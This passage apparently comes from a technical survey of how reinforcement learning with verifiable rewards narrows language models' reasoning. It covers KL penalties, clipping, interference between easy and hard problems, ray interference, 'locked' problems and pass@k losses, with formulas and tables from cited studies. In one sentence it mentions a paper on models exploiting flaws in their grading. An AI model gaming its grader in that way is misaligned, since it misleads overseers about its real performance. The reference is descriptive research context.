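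Average entropy is a poor guide to how many different answers a model still produces. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) describes a model trained to match its own most common answer instead of the correct one. The variety of its answers collapsed, yet its entropy fell by only 0.015 nats per token. The choice of answer depends on a few branching points, and averaging over thousands of routine tokens dilutes the change in entropy at those points.

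The paper also shows that training on true rewards does more than sharpen the model's existing distribution. Sharpening alone would make a wrong answer more likely if it was already the most likely one. For instance, squaring and rescaling the probabilities in the worked example would cut the chance of a correct answer from 0.40 to 0.31 if both correct solutions end in the same answer. On problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong but it sometimes found the right one, training on true rewards raised accuracy without making that wrong answer more common.

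### Why KL penalties and clipping do not bring solutions back

In theory, a KL penalty should protect every correct solution. The exact optimum of expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference model multiplies each solution's reference probability by e^(r/β), where r is the solution's reward, and rescales the results to sum to 1. With β = 0.5, the worked example gives probabilities of 0.62 for the common correct solution, 0.21 for the rare one and 0.17 for the wrong one. Both correct solutions have doubled in probability, and their ratio is still 3 to 1.

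Training falls short of this optimum partly because the penalty for losing a rare solution is very small. The usual KL term averages over the trained model's own outputs, so it penalises only outputs to which the model still assigns probability, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains. If a solution with a reference probability of 0.01 disappears and the probabilities of all other outputs grow in proportion, the KL divergence is about 0.01. At β = 0.035, the penalty is 0.00035, compared with a reward of 1 for a correct answer.

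The pull towards the reference model also weakens as a solution becomes less likely, because it is proportional to the solution's current probability. The pull on a solution's logit is about fifty times weaker when its probability has fallen to a thousandth of the original than when it has fallen to half. Training also estimates the penalty from rollouts, so a solution that never appears in them contributes nothing to the estimate. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* therefore treats the penalty as a way to slow early drift, not to recover lost solutions.

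A penalty that acts from the start can still help. In one run from that paper on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad-level problems, a penalty with β = 0.035 gave Qwen2.5-7B a pass@256 of 70.3%, compared with 68.4% for GRPO without a penalty and 69.1% for the base model. Pass@1 was 1.2 points lower than without the penalty. With only one run at one setting, the size of the benefit is uncertain.

Reversing the KL term, so that it averages over the reference model's outputs, makes it respond to solutions that the trained model has dropped. This does not guarantee much diversity either. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) proves that when one strategy earns more on average than the others, their combined share at the optimum is at most

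β × (their share in the reference model) / (the smallest gap in reward)

If the other strategies start with 70% of the probability, the gap is 0.2 and β is 0.01, they end with at most 3.5%. This is a severe loss of diversity, but a strategy with even a 1% probability would still appear in most sets of 256 attempts.

Clipping limits the incentive for change within each batch, but small changes can still accumulate over many batches. GRPO compares each sampled token's new probability with its probability when the model generated the rollout, and stops rewarding further movement once the ratio leaves a range such as 0.8 to 1.2. The next batch starts from the updated model, so a token that loses 20% of its probability in each of ten batches loses 89% in total. Clipping also applies only to sampled rollouts, so it doesn't directly limit how much probability an unsampled solution loses when others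 gain.

The upper limit can favour common choices. A limit of 1.2 on the probability ratio lets a token with probability 0.01 rise only to 0.012, while a token with probability 0.90 can rise to 1. Some methods raise this limit to maintain entropy. According to *Quantile Advantage Estimation* (2025), this prevents entropy collapse but not the later stall in accuracy.

### Why lost diversity is not yet lost pass@k

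This concentration alone does not explain a fall in pass@k. In the worked example, 100 updates reduce the probability that two correct attempts use different solutions (the diversity measure from d'Aliberti and colleagues) from 0.375 to about 0.06. But the success rate rises from 0.40 to 0.99 over the same updates, so pass@k rises at every k. Pass@k also rises in the collapse that Dang and colleagues prove, approaching 1 as the probability of the bad choice approaches 0.

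In the softmax model, each GRPO update raises the logits of sampled correct solutions, lowers those of sampled wrong ones and leaves the rest unchanged, so the odds of a correct answer can only go up. When an unsampled correct solution loses probability, the other correct solutions together gain at least that much.

Some of the diversity that models lose in practice consists of wrong answers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) separated this loss from the narrowing among correct answers in models that had been through several kinds of further training. Narrowing among correct answers accounted for 83% of the lost diversity on IFEval, a test of following instructions, but for 38% on MBPP and less than 10% on HumanEval, which are both programming benchmarks.

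Pass@k on a problem can fall only if probability moves from correct answers to wrong ones. This can happen even when the model trains on that same problem, because a real language model has no separate logit for each solution. It writes token by token, and correct and wrong solutions often share their opening steps. Reinforcing one correct solution can therefore make a wrong one with the same opening more likely and a correct one that begins differently less likely.

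Training on one problem can also lower pass@k on another. Suppose two methods both solve an easy problem, but only the rarer one can solve a harder problem, and it succeeds in 4% of attempts there. If training on the easy problem cuts the rarer method's share from 25% to 3%, as in the worked example, and the model's use of that method on the harder problem falls by the same amount, its success rate on the harder problem drops from 0.010 to 0.0012. Pass@256 on the harder problem then falls from 0.92 to 0.26, while pass@256 on the easy problem stays close to 1.

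## How learning easy problems can harm other problems

A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so an update from training on one problem also changes how it answers others. This effect, called interference, can help or harm its performance on them. Training on an easy problem lowers pass@k when the updates make correct answers to some harder problem less likely.

### The effect of one update on another problem

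Suppose the model writes solution y to problem x, and the solution gets advantage A. Plain gradient ascent then changes the parameters θ by

change in θ = η × A × ∇log π(y | x)

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the model writes y when given x, and η is the learning rate. Now take a solution y′ to a different problem x′. For a small step, its log-probability changes by roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in θ:

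change in log π(y′ | x′) ≈ η × A × [∇log π(y | x) · ∇log π(y′ | x′)]

The dot product in brackets is positive when the same parameter changes make both solutions more likely. It is negative when changes that favour one solution hurt the other, and zero when the two depend on separate parameters. Its sign and the sign of the advantage together determine what happens to y′:

| Attempt at x | Positive dot product | Negative dot product |
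|---|---|---|
| Correct (A > 0) | y′ becomes more likely | y′ becomes less likely |
| Wrong (A < 0) | y′ becomes less likely | y′ becomes more likely |

A correct solution to x′ can therefore lose probability in two ways. Training may reward a solution to x that conflicts with it, such as an algebraic one when x′ needs a diagram. Training may also penalise a wrong attempt at x that resembles it. For example, if a substitution fails on x, the model becomes less likely to try it on x′, where it would have worked.

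In GRPO, whatever a group's correct and wrong rollouts have in common cancels out, so only their differences affect other problems. An easy problem with one failure in eight rollouts still has a large weight in the update, while a hard problem with eight failures has none.

The formula describes one small step of plain gradient ascent. As *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) points out, it does not hold exactly for most training, which uses Adam, an optimiser that adjusts each parameter's step using its past gradients. That paper, which is about models exploiting flaws in their grading, also splits each update into a part from the problem's own rollouts and a part from other problems. A model with separate parameters for every problem would have only the first part, so comparing it with an ordinary model isolates the effect of sharing parameters across problems. This comparison also works under Adam,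 because Adam keeps a separate history for each parameter.

One correct solution can lose probability without lowering the problem's success rate, because other correct solutions may gain more. Barakat and colleagues therefore define interference in terms of success rates, as κ(x, x′) = ∇p(x) · ∇p(x′). A small step of size η that raises the success rate on x changes the success rate on x′ by about ηκ. The resulting change in pass@k on x′ is about ηκ times the marginal value for x′, so the same small drop in success rate lowers pass@256 far more on a hard problem than on an easy one.

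The quantity κ is symmetric. If a step that helps the easy problem harms the hard one, an equal step along the hard problem's gradient harms the easy one by the same amount. For negative interference to harm mainly the hard problems, the easy problems must therefore supply more of the training signal.

### Tracking saved solutions

In *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025) looked for negative interference in real training runs. (This is a different group from the Nguyen and colleagues who studied primacy bias.) They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO on DeepScaleR, a set of about 40,000 math problems. The runs lasted 500 steps, with 8 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

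Computing the gradient dot products directly would have taken an enormous amount of compute, so the researchers measured their effect instead. Before training, they saved four of the base model's responses to each training problem, then tracked how each update changed the log-probability of these responses. With a batch size of 64, almost all of the saved responses were to problems outside the current batch, so most of the measured change came from training on other problems.

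The 1.5B model's average pass@1 over four benchmarks rose steadily, but its pass@256 fell below the base model's after about 300 steps and kept falling. By step 300, training had covered at most half of the dataset. Pass@k can therefore fall even without repeated training on the same problems, which the runs by Yue and colleagues and by Chen, Zheng and colleagues included.

| Model (before → after GRPO, %) | MATH-500 pass@1 | MATH-500 pass@256 | Minerva pass@1 | Minerva pass@256 |
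|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 58.8 → 72.7 | 95.6 → 95.0 | 16.8 → 24.0 | 70.7 → 65.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 59.7 → 80.4 | 96.0 → 92.8 | 11.6 → 29.4 | 66.9 → 60.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.6 → 54.1 | 91.4 → 88.2 | 8.3 → 15.8 | 49.3 → 50.7 |

Over the same steps, the saved correct solutions became less likely, and each update lowered their probability more than earlier ones had. Updates also changed the probabilities of all saved responses, correct or incorrect, by larger amounts. Clipping did not prevent these changes. The share of probability ratios outside the permitted range of 0.8 to 1.2 stayed stable on the training batch but grew steadily on the saved responses.

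A fall in the probability of saved solutions does not by itself mean that problems have become harder. For a representative sample of the base model's correct solutions to one problem, the average change in log-probability is exactly

log(new success rate / old success rate) − KL divergence between the old and new mix of correct solutions

The second term grows when the model concentrates on fewer of its correct solutions. Suppose the base model solves a problem 90% of the time, using five solutions equally often. After training, it solves the problem 99% of the time, using one solution in 95% of attempts and each of the other four in 1%. The model now succeeds more often, but the saved solutions have lost about 2 nats of log-probability on average, which looks like severe interference. The measure thus combines concentration, which can be harmless, with a real loss of correct answers.

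To connect the measure to pass@k, Nguyen, La and colleagues drew pairs of checkpoints from the training run. For each pair, they compared the change in the log-probability of correct solutions to test problems with the change in pass@128. They report a strong correlation on the four benchmarks.

This correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it may seem. Both quantities drift downwards during training, so checkpoints further apart tend to show larger falls in both, even if neither causes the other. The checkpoint pairs come from the same run and overlap, so they are not independent. Both quantities also describe the same test problems, and a model that becomes less likely to write correct solutions to a problem usually solves it less often. The correlation supports the claim that, on problems the model never trained on, pass@k fell together with the probability of solutions it could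 once produce. It does not identify which training problems were responsible. Identifying them would take a more direct experiment, such as applying updates from easy problems only and then measuring success rates on a fixed set of harder ones.

The researchers found that the base model had already assigned high probability to its correct solutions on problems where training raised accuracy, and lower probability on problems where accuracy fell. They attribute this to on-policy sampling, which rarely reinforces unlikely solutions.

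### When Qwen2.5-Math stops writing code

In the paper's clearest example, the Qwen2.5-Math models choose on every problem whether to reason in natural language or by writing Python code. Nguyen, La and colleagues classed a response as code reasoning if it contained the word "python", and estimated each style's accuracy from 144 responses per problem.

On the training problems, the base model was more accurate when it reasoned in natural language than in code. During training, the share of code responses fell steadily until the model used natural language almost exclusively. This change was appropriate for AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH-500, where the base model had also been more accurate in natural language. But the model also switched to natural language on Minerva, where code had been more accurate.

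A simple model shows how the training problems could decide the style for Minerva. Let c be the share of responses that use code, and suppose that a single parameter b controls it on all problems, with c = 1/(1 + e^(−b)). If code succeeds on a problem with probability a_code and natural language with probability a_lang, the success rate is

p = c × a_code + (1 − c) × a_lang

and its derivative with respect to b is

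c(1 − c)(a_code − a_lang)

When natural language is more accurate on the training problems, the average derivative of the success rate with respect to b is negative on those problems, so training lowers b and the model uses code less on every problem. On a problem where code is more accurate, the derivative is positive, so lowering b reduces the success rate. These opposite signs are negative interference as Barakat and colleagues define it. A small advantage for natural language is enough to start the shift, and nothing in the training data would reverse it.

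After the switch, pass@1 on Minerva rose by 7 points for the 1.5B model and by almost 18 for the 7B model, so improvements in natural-language reasoning must have outweighed the loss of code on average. The harm appears only in pass@256, which fell by about 6 points for both models. In the usual version of Minerva, which has 272 problems, that is a net loss of 15 problems for the 1.5B model and 17 for the 7B model. Some of the lost problems may be ones that only code could solve.

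The switch from code to natural language may explain the Qwen models' loss on Minerva, but it doesn't explain every loss in pass@k. The Llama model, for which the researchers report no such switch, lost pass@k on three benchmarks but not on Minerva, as one would expect if losing code caused the Qwen models' loss there. The 7B Qwen model, however, also lost 3 points of pass@256 on MATH-500, where natural language was the better style, so it must have lost something besides code. One could test the explanation for Minerva directly by instructing the trained models to write code on that benchmark and checking whether they can solve the lost problems again.

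### Fewer different answers on unsolved questions

In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) looked for interference on the training questions themselves. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the Qwen2.5-7B base model with GRPO on two datasets. The easy one was the MATH training set (7,500 questions), and the medium one was 3,840 questions from the dataset released with *DAPO*.

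They treated a training run as a way of collecting samples. If the model makes 16 attempts at each question per epoch, it has made 160 attempts after ten epochs, which can be compared with 160 attempts by the unchanged base model. At first, the model in training solved new questions faster than the base model did. Later it slowed down, and eventually it had solved fewer questions than the base model had with the same number of attempts.

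The shortfall consists of questions that the base model would have solved by then but that the model in training had never solved. Training had made a first success on those questions less likely. Forgetting cannot explain the shortfall, because a question counts as solved permanently after one correct attempt.

The researchers also counted how many different final answers the model had given to each question, treating mathematically equivalent answers as the same. The model gave fewer different answers during training than the base model did, even on questions it had not yet answered correctly. GRPO gets no reward signal from those questions, so if questions did not affect each other, the model would keep answering them as the base model does. Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of diversity on solved questions carried over to unsolved ones.

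The training also included a weak KL penalty, but that should preserve variety. A more serious complication is that the trained and base models left different sets of questions unsolved, and some questions lead to more wrong answers than others. Comparing only the questions that neither model solved would remove this difference. Giving fewer distinct wrong answers is also not harmful in itself, since the model may be making fewer careless mistakes. The number of solved questions is therefore the stronger evidence of harm.

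Held-out performance also declined late in training. The table gives averages over MATH-500, AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, each from three training runs with different random seeds.

| Model and training set | pass@1, best → final | pass@32, best → final |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, easy | 0.231 → 0.215 | 0.465 → 0.395 |
| Llama, medium | 0.218 → 0.196 | 0.474 → 0.362 |
| Qwen, easy | 0.385 → 0.381 | 0.634 → 0.593 |
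| Qwen, medium | 0.403 → 0.399 | 0.627 → 0.580 |

The declines are somewhat exaggerated, because the best of many noisy checkpoints will look better than it really is. Still, pass@32 fell by 4 to 11 points and pass@1 by at most about 2. The medium dataset produced the larger decline in pass@32 for both models, but many of its questions had probably become easy for the model by the end of training. The 700 steps, with 256 questions each, amount to about 47 passes over the medium dataset and 24 over the easy one. The larger decline therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the idea that easy problems do the most harm.

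### Why easy problems win the competition

Interference between two problems is symmetric, but on-policy training favours the problem the model already solves more often. Schaul, Borsa and colleagues (2019), in *Ray Interference*, described this imbalance years before RLVR. They named it after the ray, a fish that their plot of learning paths resembles. It requires two conditions:

- negative interference, so that progress on one task undoes progress on another
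- coupling between performance and learning, so that a model learns little about a task it rarely gets right.

Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different correct action in each situation. The model has one separate parameter for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. Let p₁ and p₂ be the success rates, with u = p₁(1 − p₁) and v = p₂(1 − p₂). Under REINFORCE with very small steps, the success rates change at these speeds:

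speed of p₁ = 2u² − uv

speed of p₂ = 2v² − uv

The first term in each line is what a task gains from its own updates, and −uv is the harm from the other task's updates, which is the same for both tasks. When p₂ is small, v is small too, and the harder task's gain, 2v², is much smaller than uv. The harder task gets worse whenever u is more than twice v. Schaul and colleagues call this a winner-take-all region because following the gradient improves only one task.

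Suppose the easy task starts with a success rate of 0.50 and the hard one with 0.01. The equations then give the following path:

| Success rate, easy | Success rate, hard | Average pass@1 | pass@256, hard | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.0100 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| 0.73 | 0.0063 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.95 | 0.0025 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.73 |
| 0.999 | 0.0007 | 0.50 | 0.17 | 0.58 |

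Average accuracy nearly doubles, while pass@256 falls by more than a third. Training only follows the exact gradient of average accuracy, and the harm to the hard task comes entirely from the shared parameter.

Supervised learning has the same interference without the imbalance. When a teacher provides the correct action, the size of the update doesn't depend on how often the model chooses that action. From the same starting point, the first supervised updates raise the hard task's success rate. Schaul and colleagues show that the plateaus disappear both with supervised learning and when the model's training data come from random actions instead of its own choices.

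In the two-task example, the hard task eventually recovers. It is at its lowest point in the last row of the table. Once the model has almost nothing left to gain on the easy task, updates from the hard task dominate. The only stable end state has the model solving both tasks. Schaul and colleagues therefore present ray interference as a cause of long plateaus rather than permanent loss. With eight competing tasks, the model tended to learn the later ones one at a time, and each plateau lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

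A language model trained with small groups of rollouts may never reach the recovery. At a success rate of 0.0007, a group of eight contains a correct rollout on only about one visit in 175, and most runs end long before they repeat a problem that many times. The two tasks in the example also conflict by design, because their shared parameter can only help one at the expense of the other. Real problems often share useful skills, and Schaul and colleagues note that some systems trained on many tasks show no visible plateaus.

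### Mixing easy and hard problems

Qu and colleagues tested whether ray interference occurs in a language model. They chose 256 problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 attempts each. They trained the model either on these hard problems alone or on a mix of these and 256 problems that it solved about 30% of the time.

The mixture gave faster progress on the hard problems at first. It then reached a plateau, while training on the hard problems alone kept improving. When the researchers used easier problems, with a success rate of about 60%, the model solved even fewer hard ones. They also tried a mixture with about 1,000 easy problems. Final scores were as follows:

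| Training set (scores in %) | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.6 | 7.4 | 48.1 | 77.3 |
| 256 hard | 13.6 | 32.9 | 49.6 | 81.4 |
| 256 hard + 256 easy | 8.2 | 23.8 | 57.2 | 82.5 |
| 256 hard + 1,000 easy | 2.2 | 25.1 | 61.9 | 83.8 |

Adding 256 easy problems lowered pass@16 on the hard set by 9 points compared with hard-only training. Interference may not explain the whole drop, because hard problems also get fewer attempts if the batch size stays the same. They get half of the attempts with 256 easy problems and about a fifth with 1,024. Using 1,024 easy problems did not lower pass@16 further, although pass@1 on the hard set fell sharply. On AIME 2025, the easy problems helped, especially at pass@1.

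In a smaller experiment that controlled for the number of attempts, Qu and colleagues trained the model on one hard problem, either alone or with one of two easy problems that the model solved about equally often. One easy problem closely resembled the hard problem in its text embedding, a numerical summary of its content, and the other resembled it least.

In every run, the model learned the easy problem quickly. With the unrelated easy problem, progress on the hard problem stalled, and the model took much longer to learn it than when it trained on that problem alone. Hard-only training makes more attempts at the hard problem per step, so the researchers also plotted success against the number of rollouts spent on that problem to remove this advantage. The related easy problem did much less harm, but the paper is inconsistent about its effect. According to the main text, the model learned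 slightly faster than with the hard problem alone, but according to a figure caption, it took many more steps.

This is the most direct evidence here that training on an easy problem can impair learning on a hard one, and that the effect depends on the easy problem's content as well as its difficulty. But it involves only one hard problem and two easy ones, so it can't show how common the effect is.

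### Slower progress and lost problems

Both experiments by Qu and colleagues compare one trained model with another. Models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems solved fewer hard problems than models trained only on hard ones, but their pass@16 on hard problems was still about 24%, compared with 7% for the starting model. This kind of interference reduces the gain from training. It cannot explain why a trained model's pass@k falls below its base model's, because that requires the success rate on some problems to drop below its starting value.

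*Learning to Reason on Hard Problems with Privileged On-Policy Exploration*, an earlier version of the same work, contains some evidence of such drops. It tracks the share of problems that a model fails to solve in any of 16 rollouts during a typical run. This share first fell, as the model learned to solve new problems, and then rose. After about step 150, the model could no longer solve some problems that the base model had solved. Meanwhile, the share of problems it solved in every rollout kept increasing.

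With only 16 rollouts, some of the apparent losses will be due to chance, but chance affects every checkpoint and would not by itself make the share of unsolved problems fall and then rise. The rise shows that the model lost the ability to solve some problems it could solve earlier in the run. It would fall below its base model only if the share of unsolved problems ended above its starting level.

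The timing fits ray interference, since the losses grew as the model perfected its easier problems, but it would also fit other explanations, such as general damage from long training. To distinguish between them, researchers could continue training from the checkpoint with the fewest unsolved problems, once with the nearly perfected problems and once without them. If interference from easy problems causes the losses, the run without those problems should have smaller losses.

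## Which problems are lost and which are gained

Interference can make a model better at some problems and worse at others, and average pass@k shows only the balance. To see the two sides separately, Yang compared models problem by problem. When k equals the number of attempts drawn, n, the difference in pass@k again comes down to the problems that only one of the two models solved:

trained pass@n − base pass@n = (newly solved problems − locked problems) / all problems

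A locked problem is one that the base model solved at least once in n attempts but the trained model never solved. A newly solved problem is the reverse. Yang gives the locked problems and the difference in pass@n, which together determine the number of newly solved problems.

| Trained model | Problems | Attempts at each | Newly solved | Locked | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 1,060 | 128 | 12 | 33 | −21 |
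| ProRL-1.5B | 1,060 | 128 | 11 | 33 | −22 |
| AceReason-7B | 1,060 | 128 | 22 | 14 | +8 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 1,060 | 128 | 21 | 22 | −1 |
| GRPO, groups of 4 | 1,000 | 256 | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| GRPO, groups of 16 | 1,000 | 256 | 17 | 18 | −1 |

Even AceReason-7B, which stayed ahead of its base model at every k tested, has 14 locked problems.

Some problems look locked by chance, because a rare success often doesn't recur in a fresh sample. The base model solved 16 of DeepScaleR's 33 locked problems exactly once. If the base model's observed rates were its true rates and training had changed nothing, 13 or 14 problems would still have looked locked. But chance can also make problems look newly solved, so it doesn't explain the imbalance between lost and gained problems. It also can't explain the five problems that ProRL never solved but the base model solved at least nine times each.

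### Equal starting points, different outcomes

The base model shared by DeepScaleR and ProRL solved two AIME 2024 problems at the same rate, 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one of them 105 times in 128 and never solved the other. Yang split the 128 attempts into halves and found 53 and 52 successes on the first problem and none on the second, so the difference is not sampling noise.

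The effect of training on a problem appears to depend on more than its initial difficulty, because problems that start with similar success rates can finish with different ones. Yang tested this by fitting the average relation between success rates before and after training, then measuring how far each problem departed from it in two separate halves of the attempts. Sampling noise is independent between the halves, so a problem that departs in the same direction in both probably differs for a real reason. All 20 comparisons showed such differences. One of them was the supervised fine-tuning run that stayed ahead of its base model up to 4,096 attempts, so unequal outcomes across problems do not always produce a net loss.

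Unequal outcomes across problems give a lower pass@k than equal outcomes with the same average accuracy. Suppose two problems both start with a success rate of 0.01, and training raises their average rate to 0.015.

| | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Average success rate | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.92 |
| Trained, equal outcomes | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.015 | 0.98 |
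| Trained, unequal outcomes | 0.03 | 0.0001 | 0.015 | 0.51 |

Suppose two problems start at the same success rate, and one rises by as much as the other falls. For k of 2 or more, their average pass@k drops, because pass@k rises more slowly at higher success rates and the first problem therefore gains less than the second loses. This is an instance of Jensen's inequality.

Ignoring the spread can also mislead readers about what happens to hard problems. Researchers often describe sharpening with a single curve that relates the log-odds of success after training to the log-odds before. A slope above 1 means that problems below some level of difficulty get easier and problems above it get harder. Fitted this way, ProRL has a slope of 1.81. When Yang's model let problems with the same starting rate end at different rates, the slope fell to 0.84, and it was below 1 for all ten models refitted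 this way. The locked problems had lowered the single curve at the hard end. Yang concludes that training improved hard problems on average.

The split is clearest among the 27 problems that the base model solved exactly once. DeepScaleR locked 16 of them and ProRL locked 12. On the others, the median success rate was seven times the base model's. That figure is slightly inflated because it excludes the locked problems, which had no successes, but if the underlying success rates had not changed, the median ratio would still be 1.

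Yang then used the fitted model to estimate what would happen if every problem got the average outcome for its starting success rate. ProRL's crossover disappeared. DeepScaleR's crossover moved from k = 23 to k = 51, and its loss at k = 128 shrank from 2.0 percentage points to 0.5. Unequal outcomes therefore account for most of DeepScaleR's loss, but the average success rate on its hardest problems seems to have fallen slightly too.

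### What removing the locked problems can show

Among the models with a crossover, locked problems make up between 2% and 3% of the test set. Removing them eliminated every crossover, including those that were visible but not statistically established. At k = n this was guaranteed, because the identity above then contains only newly solved problems and the difference cannot be negative.

One of Yang's controls has a similar weakness. The control was to remove an equal number of problems that the base model had solved equally often, but that the trained model also solved. The crossovers remained. Both models had solved these problems, so they add nothing to the difference at k = n, and removing them could not have reduced the net loss.

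A more informative control removed the hardest problems the base model had solved, selecting them without looking at the trained model's results. ProRL's crossover was still established, though its loss at k = 128 fell from 2.1 points to 0.8. DeepScaleR's loss fell from 2.0 points to 0.3 and was no longer established, and the visible crossover for GRPO with groups of 16 disappeared. The losses are therefore concentrated among the hardest problems, but difficulty alone does not determine which ones a model loses.

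These removals sort test problems by what happened to them, so they show which test problems account for the loss but not which training problems or updates caused it. In particular, they do not show that easy training problems were responsible.

### One wrong answer, repeated

On locked problems, the trained models often repeat the same wrong answer rather than running out of tokens or formatting answers badly. Yang checked all 4,224 of DeepScaleR's attempts at its 33 locked problems. The model finished 99.1% of the attempts normally with an answer in the required form, and a more lenient grader found no additional correct answers. On the median locked problem, a single wrong answer made up 51% of attempts, compared with 32% on 45 similarly hard problems that the model still sometimes solved. For the problems that ProRL locked in an earlier test with a 16,000-token limit, the average share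 was 88%.

The repeated answer is often one the base model already gave frequently. On 29 of DeepScaleR's locked problems, the base model's most common answer was also wrong, and on 14 of those the trained model repeated that same answer.

In one example, the task is to find the volume left after removing every point within a certain distance of any corner of a unit cube. The eight corner pieces overlap slightly along the edges of the cube. Ignoring the overlaps gives 89/125, or 178/250, but the correct answer is 179/250. The base model found the correct answer once in 128 attempts. DeepScaleR answered 89/125 in 125 of 128 attempts. In one of those 125, its output stated that a point belonged to two of the pieces, but then rejected the correction and went back to 89/125.

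Yang offers a possible reason why one problem is lost while another of equal difficulty improves. An idealised form of training raises each solution's probability to a power, multiplies the correct ones by a constant, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two problems each have a single correct solution with a probability of 0.10. The remaining probability is all on one wrong answer in the first problem, and spread evenly over ninety wrong answers in the second. With a power of 2 and a constant of 5, the success rate falls to 0.06 on the first problem and rises to 0.85 on the second. The results differ because squaring favours large probabilities over small ones, and the most likely answer is wrong on the first problem but correct on the second.

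With a power of 1, the exact optimum of ordinary training with a KL penalty, both problems would end at 0.36. The formula therefore explains the split only if training sharpens the model's existing distribution over answers as well as rewarding correct ones. This could be tested directly by measuring how concentrated the wrong answers are before training and checking whether that predicts which problems lock.

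In the controlled runs, GRPO concentrated answers overall. Over 256 attempts per problem, the base model gave an average of 18.2 distinct final answers, and the most common one made up 51% of attempts. The four GRPO models averaged between 4.0 and 4.4 distinct answers, and the most common one made up 83% to 85% of attempts. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was 8.6 distinct answers, and the most common one made up 69% of attempts. Part of this change comes from better accuracy, because correct attempts at a problem all give the same answer.

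On seven problems, however, all four GRPO models failed every time, while the base model and the fine-tuned model each succeeded at least once. The correct answer to one of these problems is the bound given by Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far from its mean. The base model usually used a normal approximation instead and gave the Chebyshev bound once in 256 attempts, while the fine-tuned model gave it 39 times. Each GRPO model used the normal approximation in more than 80% of its attempts and never gave the Chebyshev bound. The four models share a base model and training pool, but chance alone would rarely make them all lose the same problems, so something about these problems seems to make them easy to lose.

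### Where in a solution the narrowing happens

A model can lose a solution because it no longer takes the first step, or because it takes that step and goes wrong later. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (Zhou and Li, 2026) separates these possibilities with Countdown, a puzzle where the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target. A program can list every solution, and the paper groups them by "entrance", the first number and operation. For example, 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 both make 24 from 4, 5, 7 and 9, and they share the entrance "4 ×".

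They studied a model they had trained with PPO and a public series of GRPO checkpoints, both with 3 billion parameters.

| Run | pass@1 | pass@256 | Share of all valid solutions found in 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 → 275 | 0.051 → 0.285 | 0.596 → 0.385 | 0.337 → 0.111 |
| GRPO, step 25 → 450 | 0.121 → 0.429 | 0.750 → 0.621 | 0.467 → 0.268 |

These losses are relative to an early checkpoint. Before PPO, the model had a pass@256 of only 0.228, largely because it rarely used the required answer format.

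Most of the narrowing happened in the tokens up to the first operation. Zhou and Li took valid solutions built by the program and measured how their probability changed between an early and a late checkpoint. In the PPO run, log-probability fell by 4.50 nats per token up to the first operation and by 0.28 nats per token after it. In the GRPO run, it fell by 8.08 and 0.71 nats per token, respectively.

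The late PPO model could still complete many of the solutions it no longer started. Given an entrance, it finished a valid solution 21% of the time, compared with 11% for the step-50 model given the same kind of help. Its ability to complete solutions had improved while its choice of entrances narrowed. On 33 puzzles that the model had solved at step 50 but could not solve in 2,048 attempts at step 275, it completed a solution 17.6% of the time when a workable first number and operation were inserted into its failed attempts.

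Yang's test of locked competition problems gave a very different result. Of the 22 problems that ProRL had locked at 16,000 tokens, 13 were still unsolved after 4,352 attempts at each. For nine of those 13, Yang obtained a complete, correct solution from the base model, gave ProRL its opening, and had ProRL continue from there 32 times.

| Tokens of the correct solution supplied | Successful continuations |
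|---|---|
| 8, 32 or 128 | 0 of 288 at each length |
| 512 | 2 of 288 |
| 2,048 | 6 of 256 |
| 4,096 | 44 of 256 (17.2%) |

Success at 4,096 tokens varied widely between problems. One problem supplied 32 of the 44 successes, and five of the eight problems tested at that length had none. The nine correct solutions had a median length of 5,813 tokens, so even a long prefix often left a substantial part to finish. Yang reports no comparison with the base model continuing from the same prefixes, so it is hard to tell how much of the failure comes from training and how much from the difficulty of the remaining steps.

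The two studies examined different kinds of loss, so they do not conflict. After the entrance, a Countdown solution needs only about 6 to 10 more tokens, whereas in a long competition solution the model has thousands of tokens in which to drift back to its usual wrong answer. Yang also chose problems that had stayed unsolved through thousands of attempts. Zhou and Li acknowledge that on longer tasks, carrying out the solution becomes a second obstacle.

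Their evidence from ordinary mathematics shows reduced variety more than lost problems. On GSM8K and MATH-500, they gave trained models first calculations that only the base model had used, and the models went on to a correct answer 85% and 71% of the time. But these test sets consist mostly of problems the models can already solve. In the SimpleRL-Zoo models with 7 and 14 billion parameters, the entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% and 41% over six benchmarks, while pass@64 rose from 0.754 to 0.760 in the smaller model and stayed at 0.774 in the larger. A model that uses fewer openings loses a problem only when the remaining openings lead to a wrong answer, and on Yang's locked problems, restoring the right opening was usually not enough to produce a correct answer.

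### Success rates that move towards 0 and 1

The account of polarised success rates in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* predicts both losses and gains, as Yang found. It doesn't specify which problems improve and which get worse, and Yang's results rule out the simplest answer, that easy problems improve and hard ones get worse. Describing success rates as moving "towards 1" also overstates many of the gains. For example, a problem that goes from one success in 128 attempts to seven has improved a great deal but is still hard.

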